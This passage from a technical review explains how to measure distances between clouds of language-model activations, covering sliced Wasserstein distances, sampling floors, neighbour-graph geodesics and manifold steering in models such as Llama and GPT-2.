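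If one cloud is a copy of the other shifted by a distance of 10 in 4,096 dimensions, the second term is zero and SW2 is 10/√4,096 = 10/64, or about 0.16. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the same shift gives 0.36. A raw SW2 is therefore hard to interpret without a reference value, and raw values from models of different widths are not comparable.

Multiplying the sliced distance by √*d* corrects the units, so a pure shift of 10 gives a distance of 10 in any model. With this scaling, the sampling error for the two Gaussian samples above is only a few units, compared with 88 for full W2. The distances below are scaled this way unless stated otherwise.

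Nadjahi and colleagues also found a shortcut for the shape term. Projections of high-dimensional data tend to look Gaussian, and their spread is nearly the same in every direction. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the total variances of the two clouds, summed over all coordinates, then

SW2² ≈ [‖*Δ*‖² + (√*V*₁ − √*V*₂)²]/*d*.

The formula needs no random directions, and its error goes to zero as the dimension grows, provided that the coordinates depend on each other only weakly. Activation clouds often have a few dominant directions, which can violate this condition. When the formula is accurate, SW2 depends almost entirely on the distance between the means and the difference in overall spread. An investigator should compute SW2 both with the formula and with random directions, because only the gap between the two results could reflect a subtler difference in shape.

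### How many directions

For a pure shift, each direction gives ‖*Δ*‖² times the square of one coordinate of a random unit vector. In high dimensions that coordinate is nearly Gaussian, and the square of a Gaussian variable with mean zero has a standard deviation √2 times its mean. Averaging over *L* directions divides this by √*L*, so the relative error of the squared distance is about √(2/*L*). That is 14 per cent with 100 directions, 4.5 per cent with 1,000 and 1.4 per cent with 10,000. The relative error of SW2 itself is half as large.

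Some differences need more random directions than a shift does. If the second cloud is more spread out than the first along a single direction, the contribution of each random direction depends on the fourth power of a coordinate instead of the square. For a modest stretch, the relative error of the squared distance is about 33 per cent with 100 random directions and 10 per cent with 1,000.

The number of random directions needed depends on whether the goal is to estimate the average over all directions or to find one that points along the shift. Estimating the average to within 5 per cent takes about 1,000 directions for a shift in either 500 or 5,000 dimensions. Random search is impractical for finding a direction along the shift, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with it. The literature seems to disagree about the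 effect of dimension because its claims concern different goals. Tran and colleagues write that slicing needs exponentially more directions as dimension increases. *Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (2022) bounds the number needed for a fixed absolute error, and this bound does not grow with dimension as long as the spread of the projected clouds stays bounded.

The investigator can estimate the error from the run itself, without a bound. *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) explains that the error depends on the number of directions, *L*, and on how much the one-dimensional distances vary between them. The standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by √*L*, therefore gives a standard error for SW2². Using the same directions for every comparison also stops differences between random draws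 from affecting the ranking.

### The floor

The floor is the SW2 between two samples from one distribution. If both samples have *n* points and total variance *V*, the chance difference between their means contributes about 2*V*/*n* to the scaled squared distance, and differences in shape add more. In the Gaussian example *V* is 4,096, so the means alone give a floor of 2.9 for samples of 1,000 and 13.2 for samples of 47, the number of harmful answers in Xu's jailbreak study. The floor for 47 points is higher than a real shift of 10.

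A direct way to estimate the floor is to split one cloud's texts at random into two halves, compute the distance between the halves, and repeat with new splits. The halves must be the same size as the clouds in the real comparison, so if each behaviour has 1,000 activations, comparisons both within and between behaviours should use 500 against 500.

A difference can still be detected when the floor is high, but the correction has to subtract the squared floor from the squared distance. With 47 points per cloud and a real shift of 10, the means contribute 13.2² + 10² = 274 to the squared distance, so the distance is 16.6. Subtracting the squared floor leaves 100, whose square root is the true shift of 10, whereas subtracting the floor from the unsquared distance leaves only 3.4. The squared correction is exact on average for a pure shift and approximate when the clouds also differ in shape.

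Unequal sample sizes change the floor. In the same example, the means contribute 3.3 when both clouds have 752 points, as Xu's refusals did, and 9.6 when one has 752 and the other 47. If an investigator compared 752 refusals with the smaller set of harmful answers, and then with a second set of 752 refusals, the harmful answers would appear further away even if all three clouds came from the same distribution. Subsampling every cloud to the same size prevents this.

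A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, automatically accounts for the floor because each shuffled pair of clouds has the same sizes as the real pair. With slicing, the test needs little compute because the projections don't depend on the labels. The investigator projects the pooled activations and sorts each list once, then reassigns the labels for every shuffle.

With thousands of points, a shift too small to matter can have a tiny p-value, so a useful report includes the scaled distance, the floor, the p-value and the typical spread within each cloud.

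### Four alternatives

The simplest alternative is the centroid distance, ‖*Δ*‖, but it misses any difference that doesn't change the mean. It is always worth computing alongside SW2, because the mean-shift formula then gives the share of the squared distance that comes from shape. If the scaled SW2 is 10.2 and the centroid distance is 10, their squares are about 104 and 100, so only about 4 of the 104 comes from shape.

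Max-sliced distance uses the single direction along which the two clouds lie furthest apart. For a pure shift, it equals the full length of the shift, and the direction may be useful as a probe. But it misses differences that are small in every direction and large in total. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) points out that computing the max-sliced distance requires optimisation, whereas random sampling is enough for the average sliced distance. The optimisation may stop at a direction that isn't the best. It can also fit chance differences, so the investigator should find the direction on one part of the data and measure the distance on another.

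Gaussian W2 treats both clouds as Gaussian, which gives an exact formula in terms of their means and their covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₂:

W2² = ‖*Δ*‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½],

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. It takes account of which directions each cloud varies along, but misses any feature that the covariance doesn't record, such as clusters or a hole in the middle. It also needs many points. A sample of 1,000 has no variance at all in most of 4,096 dimensions, so two samples from the same distribution can look far apart.

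Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares clouds using similarities between points instead of distances. A function called a kernel measures similarity, giving values near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. A common kernel is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2*h*²), where *h* is its width. MMD² is the average similarity within the first cloud, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Leaving out each point's similarity to itself makes MMD² zero on average, instead of positive, when the distributions are the same.

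MMD's weakness is that it depends on *h*. If *h* is much larger than every distance in the data, MMD is approximately the centroid distance divided by *h*. If *h* is much smaller than the gap between the clouds, every similarity between them is close to zero, and moving them further apart barely changes MMD. Many researchers set *h* to the median distance between points, but comparing several pairs of clouds requires the same *h* for all of them.

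The table gives a failure case for each measure, including SW2. The max-sliced and SW2 rows use Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions.

| Measure | The two clouds | W2 | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Half the points at −5 and half at 5; all points at 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Max-sliced distance | Standard deviation 1 in every coordinate; 1.5 in every coordinate | 32 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian W2 | A ring of radius 1; a Gaussian blob with the same mean and covariance | 0.48 | 0 |
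| MMD with *h* = 1 | Two tight clusters 5 apart; the same clusters 50 apart | 5; 50 | 1.41; 1.41 |
| SW2, scaled | Variance 1 along 100 directions; variance 1 along 100 others | 14.1 | 1.0 |

The last row could plausibly occur with behaviours. Honest answers might vary along one set of directions and deceptive answers along another, while the two clouds have the same mean and total variance. A random direction overlaps slightly with both sets, so the projections are almost identical and SW2 is very small. Gaussian W2 would give the right answer if there were enough points to estimate the covariances.

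### Informative slices

In the pure-shift example, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the shift, so many researchers have tried to pick better directions than random ones. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews their methods, which include weighted directions and non-linear projections.

Tran and colleagues argue that this effort is often unnecessary. Suppose both clouds lie in the same flat, *k*-dimensional subspace. The projection of a cloud onto a random direction then depends only on the part of that direction inside the subspace, and the rest just shrinks the result. Averaged over all directions, the shrinkage is a single constant. For the squared distance it is *k*/*d*:

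SW2² in the full space = (*k*/*d*) × SW2² in the subspace.

For example, the ring and the Gaussian blob from the table have an unscaled SW2 of 0.23 in their own plane. If that plane lies inside a 4,096-dimensional space, *k*/*d* is 2/4,096 and SW2 falls to 0.005, although the shapes are unchanged.

They tested the consequences on tasks where a program moves points step by step to reduce their distance to a target. Each method used its default settings and its best step size, and ordinary slicing used 50 directions. In one test, the target was 300 points forming a knot in a plane inside a 100-dimensional space. The final W2 distance to the target was 0.0004 with ordinary slicing and 0.0303 with the max-sliced version. In a test on images of handwritten digits, ordinary slicing took 441 seconds and the max-sliced version took 7,232.

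These results carry over only partly to measurement. In training, a constant factor doesn't matter, because a larger step size makes up for it. An investigator who reports a distance has no step size to adjust and must undo the shrinkage explicitly. Multiplying by a constant also can't restore a difference that averaging has hidden. In the last row of the table, both clouds lie in a shared subspace of 200 dimensions, and even there SW2 is only 0.07 without scaling.

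### Double slicing for collections of texts

All the distances so far treat a behaviour as one cloud of points, but each text supplies many activations, so the investigator has to keep one token's activation per text, average the activations, or pool them all as if they were independent. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this choice by treating each text as its own cloud and comparing two collections of clouds.

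Their purpose is to judge how closely the output of a text generator matches real text. They run both sets of texts through one fixed model and record the activation at every token. Double slicing then works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction, project every token of every text onto it, and sort the results within each text. Each text is now an increasing curve, its quantile function.
2. Draw a random weighting function, multiply each curve by it and add up the result. Each text is now a single number.
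3. Sort the numbers for the two collections, pair them in order and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat with new directions and weightings, average, take the square root and multiply by √*d*.

The second step preserves information that averaging would lose. For example, if one text has projections of −1 and 1 and another has projections of −5 and 5, both sets average zero, but a weighting that emphasises the higher projections separates them.

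Kornhardt and colleagues tested the distance on mode collapse, a failure in which a generator keeps producing the same output. They replaced more and more of 3,000 real texts with copies of a single one. Their distance rose sharply, but two standard scores did not reveal the problem. The average variety of tokens within a text hardly changed, and generative perplexity, which is lower when a reference model assigns the texts higher probability, improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

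With 5,000 texts per collection and activations from Dream 7B, two sets of real web text were 2.07 apart. This distance is the floor, the difference that sampling noise alone produces. Text from an ordinary language model was 22.2 from real text, which is too far above the floor to be sampling noise. Text from the worst generator in the main comparison was 71.1 away.

The comparison with human judgement is less conclusive. Earlier research ranked eight combinations of model and sampling method by how human-like people found their text. With GPT-2 Large, the new distance had a rank correlation of 0.881 with that ranking, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE, an established score that groups texts into clusters. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight can produce a gap that size. With Dream 7B the gap was larger, 0.952 against 0.881.

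With GPT-2 Large, the result was stable at about 1,024 directions and 1,024 weightings, and for samples of up to roughly 5,000 texts, the choice of texts caused more error than the number of directions. Computing the distance took about a second, compared with 71 seconds for the activations.

The method could suit comparisons of behaviours, because it treats each text as the unit of analysis and the tokens within a text need not be independent. Kornhardt and colleagues did not test it for that purpose. They took their activations from a separate model that reads the finished texts, so these activations reflect differences in the writing, not in the computation that produced it.

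### Wasserstein distances inside language models

Few papers apply Wasserstein distances directly to language-model activations, and none of those below uses SW2 to compare the activation clouds of two behaviours.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used a Wasserstein distance to help detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They asked six models questions in English and Arabic and recorded the activations at every second layer. They turned each activation into probabilities with the softmax function, computed the Wasserstein distance between successive recorded layers, and averaged it over the answer's tokens. The resulting curve shows how much the activation changes between recorded layers within one answer.

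The Wasserstein curves mostly reflected the model's architecture. ALLaM's peaked in the middle layers, Ministral's rose gradually, and those of Qwen2.5 and SILMA spiked early. These patterns appeared whether or not the answer was a hallucination. Cosine similarity between the same layers separated true from false answers better, especially in the upper layers. This evidence comes from plots of representative examples. The classifier experiments grouped the Wasserstein and cosine features together, so they do not show what the Wasserstein distance contributes alone.

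The way they applied the distance may also have limited its performance. Transport needs a meaningful distance between the positions of the mass, but the coordinates of an activation have no natural order, so moving mass from coordinate 5 to coordinate 6 is no smaller a change than moving it to coordinate 4,000. Pooling the values without regard to position avoids that problem but discards which coordinate holds which value. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against comparing clouds of activations, where the Euclidean distance between points measures how far mass moves.

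The distance has been more useful for positions in a sentence, which do have an order. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, studied a German-to-English translation model with six decoder layers. They measured how unevenly the model spread its attention over the source sentence by calculating the W1 distance from a uniform spread. In detecting translations with no basis in the source, this score reached an AUC of 0.946 at the third layer but fell to 0.750 at the last. For translations that repeated themselves, the last-layer AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. On summaries, where a model can attend to the right words and still misreport them, the method's balanced accuracy was about 57 per cent, compared with 70 to 74 per cent for a trained detector.

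*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) comes closer to comparing activation clouds. It divides a model's reasoning into short, overlapping windows and treats the last-layer activations in each window as a small cloud. The W1 distance between windows helps to assign credit for a right or wrong answer to particular stretches of the reasoning. The paper reports that differences relevant to correctness changed the shape of the clouds as well as their means, which is the main argument for using a Wasserstein distance instead of centroid distance. However, the method uses the full W1 distance on small clouds, where the floor is highest. Using windows of equal length only partly solves this problem, because the floor also depends on how spread out the activations are.

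*Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the sliced distance as a training objective. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with very few bits, and the added objective pulls the compressed model's distributions towards their targets. A training objective only has to fall as the match improves, so success in training doesn't show that its values are reliable measurements.

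## Shortest paths through a neighbour graph

A geodesic has to stay where there are data, so its length, unlike the Wasserstein distance, depends on what lies between two clouds of activations. Nobody knows the exact surface underlying a cloud, so researchers approximate it with a neighbour graph, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, and look for the shortest path through the graph.

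### The Isomap procedure

The standard method comes from Isomap, an algorithm for drawing low-dimensional maps of data, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. On a curved surface, the straight-line distance between two close points is nearly the same as the distance along the surface. A chain of short hops can therefore approximate a long path:

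1. Link each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. Links work in both directions, so two points share a link if either is among the other's *k* nearest.
2. Give each link a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends.
3. Choose two endpoints and find the route between them with the smallest total length.
4. Divide that length by the straight-line distance between the same two endpoints.

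The result of the last step is the geodesic-to-Euclidean ratio. It is 1 if the route is straight and can never be lower.

Dijkstra's algorithm carries out the third step. It gives the starting point a distance of 0 and every other point a distance of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed point and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the running time as about *N*² steps for *N* points, or 25 million for 5,000 activations.

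How the links are weighted affects which path is shortest. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* analyses what the shortest path distance converges to under different weightings. If length is just the number of links, routes through sparse regions look short because the links there are long.

### The weekday circle

Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Tiblias and colleagues give the straight-line distance between two points on such a circle as 2 sin(*πδ*), where *δ* is the shorter arc between them as a fraction of the circumference. Neighbouring days (*δ* = 1/7) are 0.868 apart, and Monday and Thursday (*δ* = 3/7) are 1.95 apart.

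With *k* = 2, each day links to the day before and the day after. Dijkstra's algorithm gives distances from Monday of 0.868 to Tuesday and Sunday, 1.74 to Wednesday and Saturday, and 2.60 to Thursday and Friday. The straight-line distance from Monday to Thursday is 1.95, so the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance is 1.34. The true arc is 2.69 long, so the graph path is about 3 per cent too short, because each link cuts slightly inside the curve.

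The ratio depends heavily on *k*:

| *k* | Days linked to Monday | Shortest path to Thursday | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sunday, Tuesday | 2.60 | 1.34 |
| 4 | Saturday, Sunday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 6 | All | 1.95 | 1.00 |

### When graph paths approach geodesics

*Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* (Arias-Castro and Le Gouic, 2017) restates and extends an early proof about Isomap. The proof covers graphs that link every pair of points within a fixed distance *r* of each other, a common alternative to linking each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. The error in the graph distances depends on two properties of the data. The sampling gap, *ε*, is the greatest distance from any place on the surface to the nearest data point. The curvature, *κ*, is 1 for a circle of radius 1 and 2 for a circle of radius 1/2.

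- If *ε* is at most *r*/4, the graph path is at most 1 + 4*ε*/*r* times as long as the geodesic.
- If *κr* is at most 1/3, and *r* is too short to jump between separate stretches of the surface, the geodesic is at most 1 + 0.2*κ*²*r*² times as long as the graph path. (The published statement omits *κ*², but the proof includes it.)

Links must therefore be long compared with the gaps between data points and short compared with the bends in the surface. The seven weekdays are too few to meet both requirements. Their sampling gap is 0.45, so *r* would have to be at least 1.78, but the curvature condition limits it to 0.33. It takes 38 evenly spaced points to satisfy both. A path can still be accurate when the conditions fail, as the 3 per cent error shows, but its accuracy is no longer guaranteed.

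The sampling condition is much harder to meet in higher dimensions. Halving the gap takes about 2^*d* times as many points, the same factor as for halving the error of the full Wasserstein distance. Tenenbaum and colleagues proved a similar result for graphs built with *k* neighbours, but warned that strong curvature or uneven density can make the required sample impractically large. They also noted that *k* is easier to set than a radius, but can give misleading results when the local dimension varies across the data. This could easily happen with activations, for example if refusals vary in fewer ways than compliant answers.

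### Years in GPT-2

Modell and colleagues applied the method to the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They took activations from layer 7, kept only the part that a sparse autoencoder associated with years, and built a graph with *k* = 10, the smallest value that kept the graph connected. Sorting the activations by path length from the average activation for 1900 put the years in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

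Recent years lay further apart, so the path lengths were not proportional to the number of years between two dates. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between path length and difference on this scale was 0.99. They chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. This problem doesn't affect the ordering result, since both scales put the years in the same order.

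### False links

A false link joins two points that are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. If Monday and Thursday had a direct link on the weekday circle, the shortest path between them would fall from 2.60 to 1.95. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance would then be 1, the same as for two points on a straight line.

The damage can be far larger. In the earlier example of a ring cut open between two marked points, one link across the cut shortens the path between those points from 6.2 to 0.06, and it also shortens the paths between a quarter of all pairs of points on the ring.

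A single stray point can create many false links. Suppose an activation lies at the centre of the weekday circle, at a distance of 1 from every day. With *k* = 3, it becomes the third neighbour of all seven days, so no two days are more than 2 apart through the graph. This shortens the path for seven of the 21 pairs and lowers the Monday to Thursday ratio from 1.34 to 1.03. Modell and colleagues warn that false links can cause "enormous errors" and that investigators often have to remove them by hand.

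Cukierski and Foran (2008), in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts*, propose finding false links by counting how many shortest paths use each link. The method suits a sheet, where shortest paths generally spread over many routes but an unusually large number pass through a false link. It fails on the cut ring because the false link closes the ring, so every link is then on the same number of shortest paths.

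### Infinite distances

If no chain of links joins two points, they lie in separate components of the graph. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) defines the distance between them as infinite. Dijkstra's algorithm also returns infinity, because it starts with that value and never updates it for a point it can't reach. Disconnected graphs occur in practice, for example at one layer of Qwen3 in *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*.

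Whether the distance between two activations is infinite depends on the sample and the value of *k* used to build the graph. Suppose 20 activations for each day of the week form seven tight clusters, one per day. Each activation has 19 close neighbours from its own day, so with any *k* up to 19 the graph can split into seven components, which makes the distance from Monday to Thursday infinite. At *k* = 20, every activation must link to at least one from another day. Collecting more activations per day makes the split more likely at a fixed *k*, because each cluster contains more close neighbours.

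Several things can produce an infinite distance, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| A real gap in the data | Large components stay separate over a wide range of *k* and after adding varied prompts |
| *k* too small | The components join when *k* rises slightly |
| Sparse sampling | New prompts that fall between the two conditions join the components |
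| Outliers | One component is tiny and the rest of its condition lies elsewhere |
| A bad endpoint | Other endpoints from the same two conditions give finite distances |

In a graph built with *k* neighbours, every point has at least *k* links, so the smallest possible component has *k* + 1 points. A tiny component is therefore often a set of near-duplicates, such as answers that follow one template. A fixed-radius graph, by contrast, can isolate single outliers. Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest deleting the few points that have infinite distances to most of the data.

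Two behaviours can occupy the same subspace even when there is a real gap between their activations. For example, two tight clusters at −5 and 5 on the same line share a one-dimensional subspace, but a graph with a small *k* has no path between them. A gap also doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms, since the prompts may not have produced the activations in between.

### Choosing the endpoints

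Many investigators want one path between two behaviours. The clouds' centroids are the obvious endpoints, but a centroid usually isn't one of the data points. Adding the centroid of the seven weekdays to the graph would have the same effect as the stray activation at the centre of the circle.

Arias-Castro and Le Gouic replace any endpoint outside the sample with the nearest data point. This works for a compact cloud, such as activations for the single year 1900, but the choice is arbitrary when the endpoint is the centre of a ring, because every point on the ring is equally close to it. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a smooth surface and measuring along it in 150 small steps, so every intermediate point lies on the surface.

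To compare two behaviours, it is safer to use many pairs of real activations, one from each condition. If the same prompts appear under both conditions, pairing by prompt keeps the topic fixed. Otherwise the investigator can draw pairs at random, using a rule chosen before looking at the graph. The report should give the median ratio of path length to straight-line distance among connected pairs, and the share of pairs with no path, because the median leaves those pairs out. Both lengths in a ratio must have the same endpoints, because dividing a path between two data points by the distance between two centroids can give a result below 1.

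### Checking the result

Researchers disagreed early on about the choice of *k*. In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability* (2002), Balasubramanian and Schwartz added a little noise to 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Isomap then produced a badly folded map with a linking radius of 5, which had worked on the clean data. Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the same level of noise caused no trouble at radii between 4.3 and 4.6.

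Their reply recommends trying a range of neighbourhood sizes and plotting two quantities. The first is the share of points outside the graph's largest connected component, which rises when neighbourhoods are too small. The second is the share of variance in path lengths that a flat map fails to reproduce, which rises when false links appear. On the noisy roll, this second share was 0.25 at a radius of 5 and at most 0.01 at radii between 3.5 and 4.6. With the best radius, the method tolerated noise of up to about 12 per cent of the separation between layers of the roll, or 20 per cent with 2,000 points.

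A sweep can find a good radius without prior knowledge of the surface, but the flat-map criterion assumes that the surface unrolls flat. A perfect ring doesn't unroll flat, and a two-dimensional map of it leaves about 4 per cent of the variance unexplained. For activations, the investigator can plot the median ratio and the component sizes against *k* and look for a range where both are stable. Using the smallest *k* that connects everything is riskier, because one remote group of points can require a large *k* for the whole cloud, which can create false links elsewhere.

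Resampling shows whether a result depends on a few points. If a stray activation creates a shortcut, random halves of the data will omit it about half the time, so the path length will jump between two values. The investigator should drop whole texts, and should also reduce *k* in proportion because halving the data at a fixed *k* makes every neighbourhood larger.

Noise alone can produce a ratio above 1, so the ratio also needs a baseline. Suppose 11 points lie along a straight line, 1 apart, and noise in many other dimensions adds a sideways distance of 1 between any two of them. Each hop is then √2 long, so a path of ten hops measures 14.1, while the straight-line distance between its ends is 10.05. The ratio is 1.41, higher than for the weekday circle, although the underlying line has no curve. Running the same code on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and number of points gives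 a baseline for data without curved structure.

Shuffling the labels changes which pairs of activations count as honest–deceptive, but leaves the graph's links and components unchanged. If the graph has two equal components, each containing equal numbers of honest and deceptive activations, then half of the honest–deceptive pairs have an infinite distance, and about half still do after shuffling. The split between components must therefore come from something other than honesty, such as the format of the prompts.

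Finally, the investigator should list the condition of every point along the path. A route from honest to deceptive activations may pass through a third condition, or cross back and forth between the two. The proportions need a baseline too, because if three conditions supply equal numbers of points and mix freely, about a third of the intermediate points will come from each. The list also helps to catch inconsistent results, because if the path passes through a third condition, at least part of that condition must lie in the same component as both endpoints, at a finite distance from each.

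## Paths defined by the model's outputs, and steering along them

A neighbour graph measures every link by Euclidean distance, so a step's length does not depend on its direction. But a large step in one direction may leave a language model's next-word probabilities unchanged, while a small step in another changes the answer. Researchers can instead measure each step by how much it changes the output, which can change which activations count as close and which path between them is shortest. They can then move an activation along a path while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

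### Measuring a step by its effect

Let *F* be the part of the model that turns an activation at a chosen layer into a probability distribution over possible answers. A small step *v* in activation space changes the output by approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* holds the derivative of every output with respect to every coordinate of the activation. Let *G* be a matrix that measures change in the output distribution, so that a small change *u* has squared length *u*′*Gu* (the prime marks a transpose). Substituting *Jv* for *u* gives the squared length of the step:

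(*Jv*)′*G*(*Jv*) = *v*′*J*′*GJv*.

The matrix *J*′*GJ* is called the pullback metric because it carries a measure of length from output space back to activation space. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps.

The Fisher metric is a standard choice for *G*. If the probability of answer *i* changes from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ, the squared Fisher length is Σ *u*ᵢ²/*p*ᵢ, so the same change counts for more when the answer is unlikely. With two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 1 to 2 per cent gives a length about four times as great as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

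The other common choice is the Hellinger distance, ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For small changes, it equals the Fisher length divided by √8, so both choices give the same shortest paths.

Most directions have zero length under the pullback metric. The output has eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens. Only seven of them are independent, so at least 4,089 of 4,096 independent directions have zero length. Researchers therefore add a small multiple, *ε*, of the ordinary squared length, so that every step has positive length.

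### A two-coordinate example

If the pullback metric were the same everywhere, straight lines would still be the shortest paths, so the shortest path bends only when the effect of a step depends on where it starts.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model answers yes or no. The probability of yes is 0.9 at the origin and falls steadily to 0.1 at a distance of 1. Halfway out it is 0.5, and a step of 0.1 away from the origin lowers it by 0.08. The squared Fisher length of that step is 0.08²/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0256, so its Fisher length is 0.16. A step of 0.1 at right angles to that one hardly changes the probability, so its Fisher length is close to zero.

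The table compares two paths from (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

| Path | Euclidean length | Fisher length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the origin | 2 | 3.71 |
| Half circle around the origin | 3.14 | 0 |

Along the straight path, the probability of yes rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.1, while along the half circle it stays at 0.1. With *ε* = 0.01, the half circle has a length of 0.31 and the straight path is longer than 3.7, so the shortest path goes around the region where the probability is high.

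A metric based on outputs does not by itself put answers in a sensible order. Suppose the model is certain of Monday at one end of a path and certain of Thursday at the other. If the path can pass through any distribution, the shortest Hellinger path moves probability directly from Monday to Thursday, with an even blend of the two halfway. A path that passes through certainty about Tuesday and then about Wednesday is three times as long. To get the calendar order, researchers have to restrict the path to distributions that the model produces on ordinary prompts.

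### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues impose this restriction by fitting a curve to the model's ordinary outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays (49 prompts), months (84), letters (48) and ages (909), such as what day comes four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and the probability of every possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens.

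They then fitted two curves for each task:

1. They used PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions and averaged those that shared a correct answer.
2. They drew a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, exactly through these averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and had two ends for letters and ages.
3. They averaged the output distributions in the same way, took square roots, and drew a second curve through the results. They constrained it so that every point on it corresponds to a valid distribution.

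They call the first curve the activation manifold and the second the behaviour manifold. Lengths along the two curves were nearly proportional. Straight-line distances between activations matched lengths along the behaviour manifold less well.

To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 successive points along the activation manifold, then repeated this with 50 points along a straight line. They scored each path by its energy, which is the sum of the distances −ln Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) between the output *p* at each point and the nearest distribution *q* on the behaviour manifold. The energy is low if the outputs stay close to that manifold.

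The table gives their main results. Its last column belongs to a reverse experiment, which started from the outputs.

| Task | Correlation with length on the behaviour manifold (curve, line) | Energy (curve, line) | Fit to the activation manifold, *R*² (reverse search, line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
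| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

Steering along the curve had about 2.8 times less energy on average than steering along the straight line, and it moved probability through neighbouring answers in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between distant answers, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes had a higher probability than any single answer.

The energies understate this difference. The sum Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) measures the overlap between two distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. On weekdays, the average overlap with the behaviour manifold works out at about 99 per cent for the curve and 98 per cent for the line. On ages, it is about 90 per cent for the curve and 76 per cent for the line. Energy depends only on the nearest ordinary output, not on the order of outputs along the path, so a path that stayed on Monday and then switched instantly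 to Thursday would score almost perfectly.

The curve also had a built-in advantage because it passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday. Inserting those averages should make the model answer Tuesday and Wednesday, whatever the curve does in between. A stricter baseline would join the same averages with straight segments, which would show whether the smooth bends matter. Straight-line steering also replaced the whole activation, while curve steering replaced 64 components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation.

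The reverse experiment is less open to the first objection because it did not use the activation averages between the two endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce it. They started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points in 32 dimensions to match the model's outputs to 20 target distributions as closely as possible. In all four tasks, the resulting path lay closer to the activation manifold than the straight line did, even though the search started from that line.

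The *R*² counts only departures in the directions that the fitted curve occupies, so it would not detect a path that departed in other directions. Layer 28 is also near the end of the model, where one would expect activations to resemble outputs, so the same result in a middle layer would be stronger evidence that the two shapes are linked.

The approach also worked for surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over it, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations. Steering along one of its coordinates moved the predicted position horizontally on the grid, and steering along the other moved it vertically with little effect on the horizontal position.

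They found the largest difference between curved and straight paths in a small video model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. Distances along the curves fitted to activations and to behaviour correlated at 0.99, but straight-line distances between activations correlated with behaviour at only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so distant car positions can have nearby activations. From activations halfway along a straight line, the model drew the car blurred or in an ambiguous position.

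### Beliefs about a list of numbers

The tasks above have a fixed set of correct answers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that the model has to infer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so its output shows the mean and standard deviation it has inferred.

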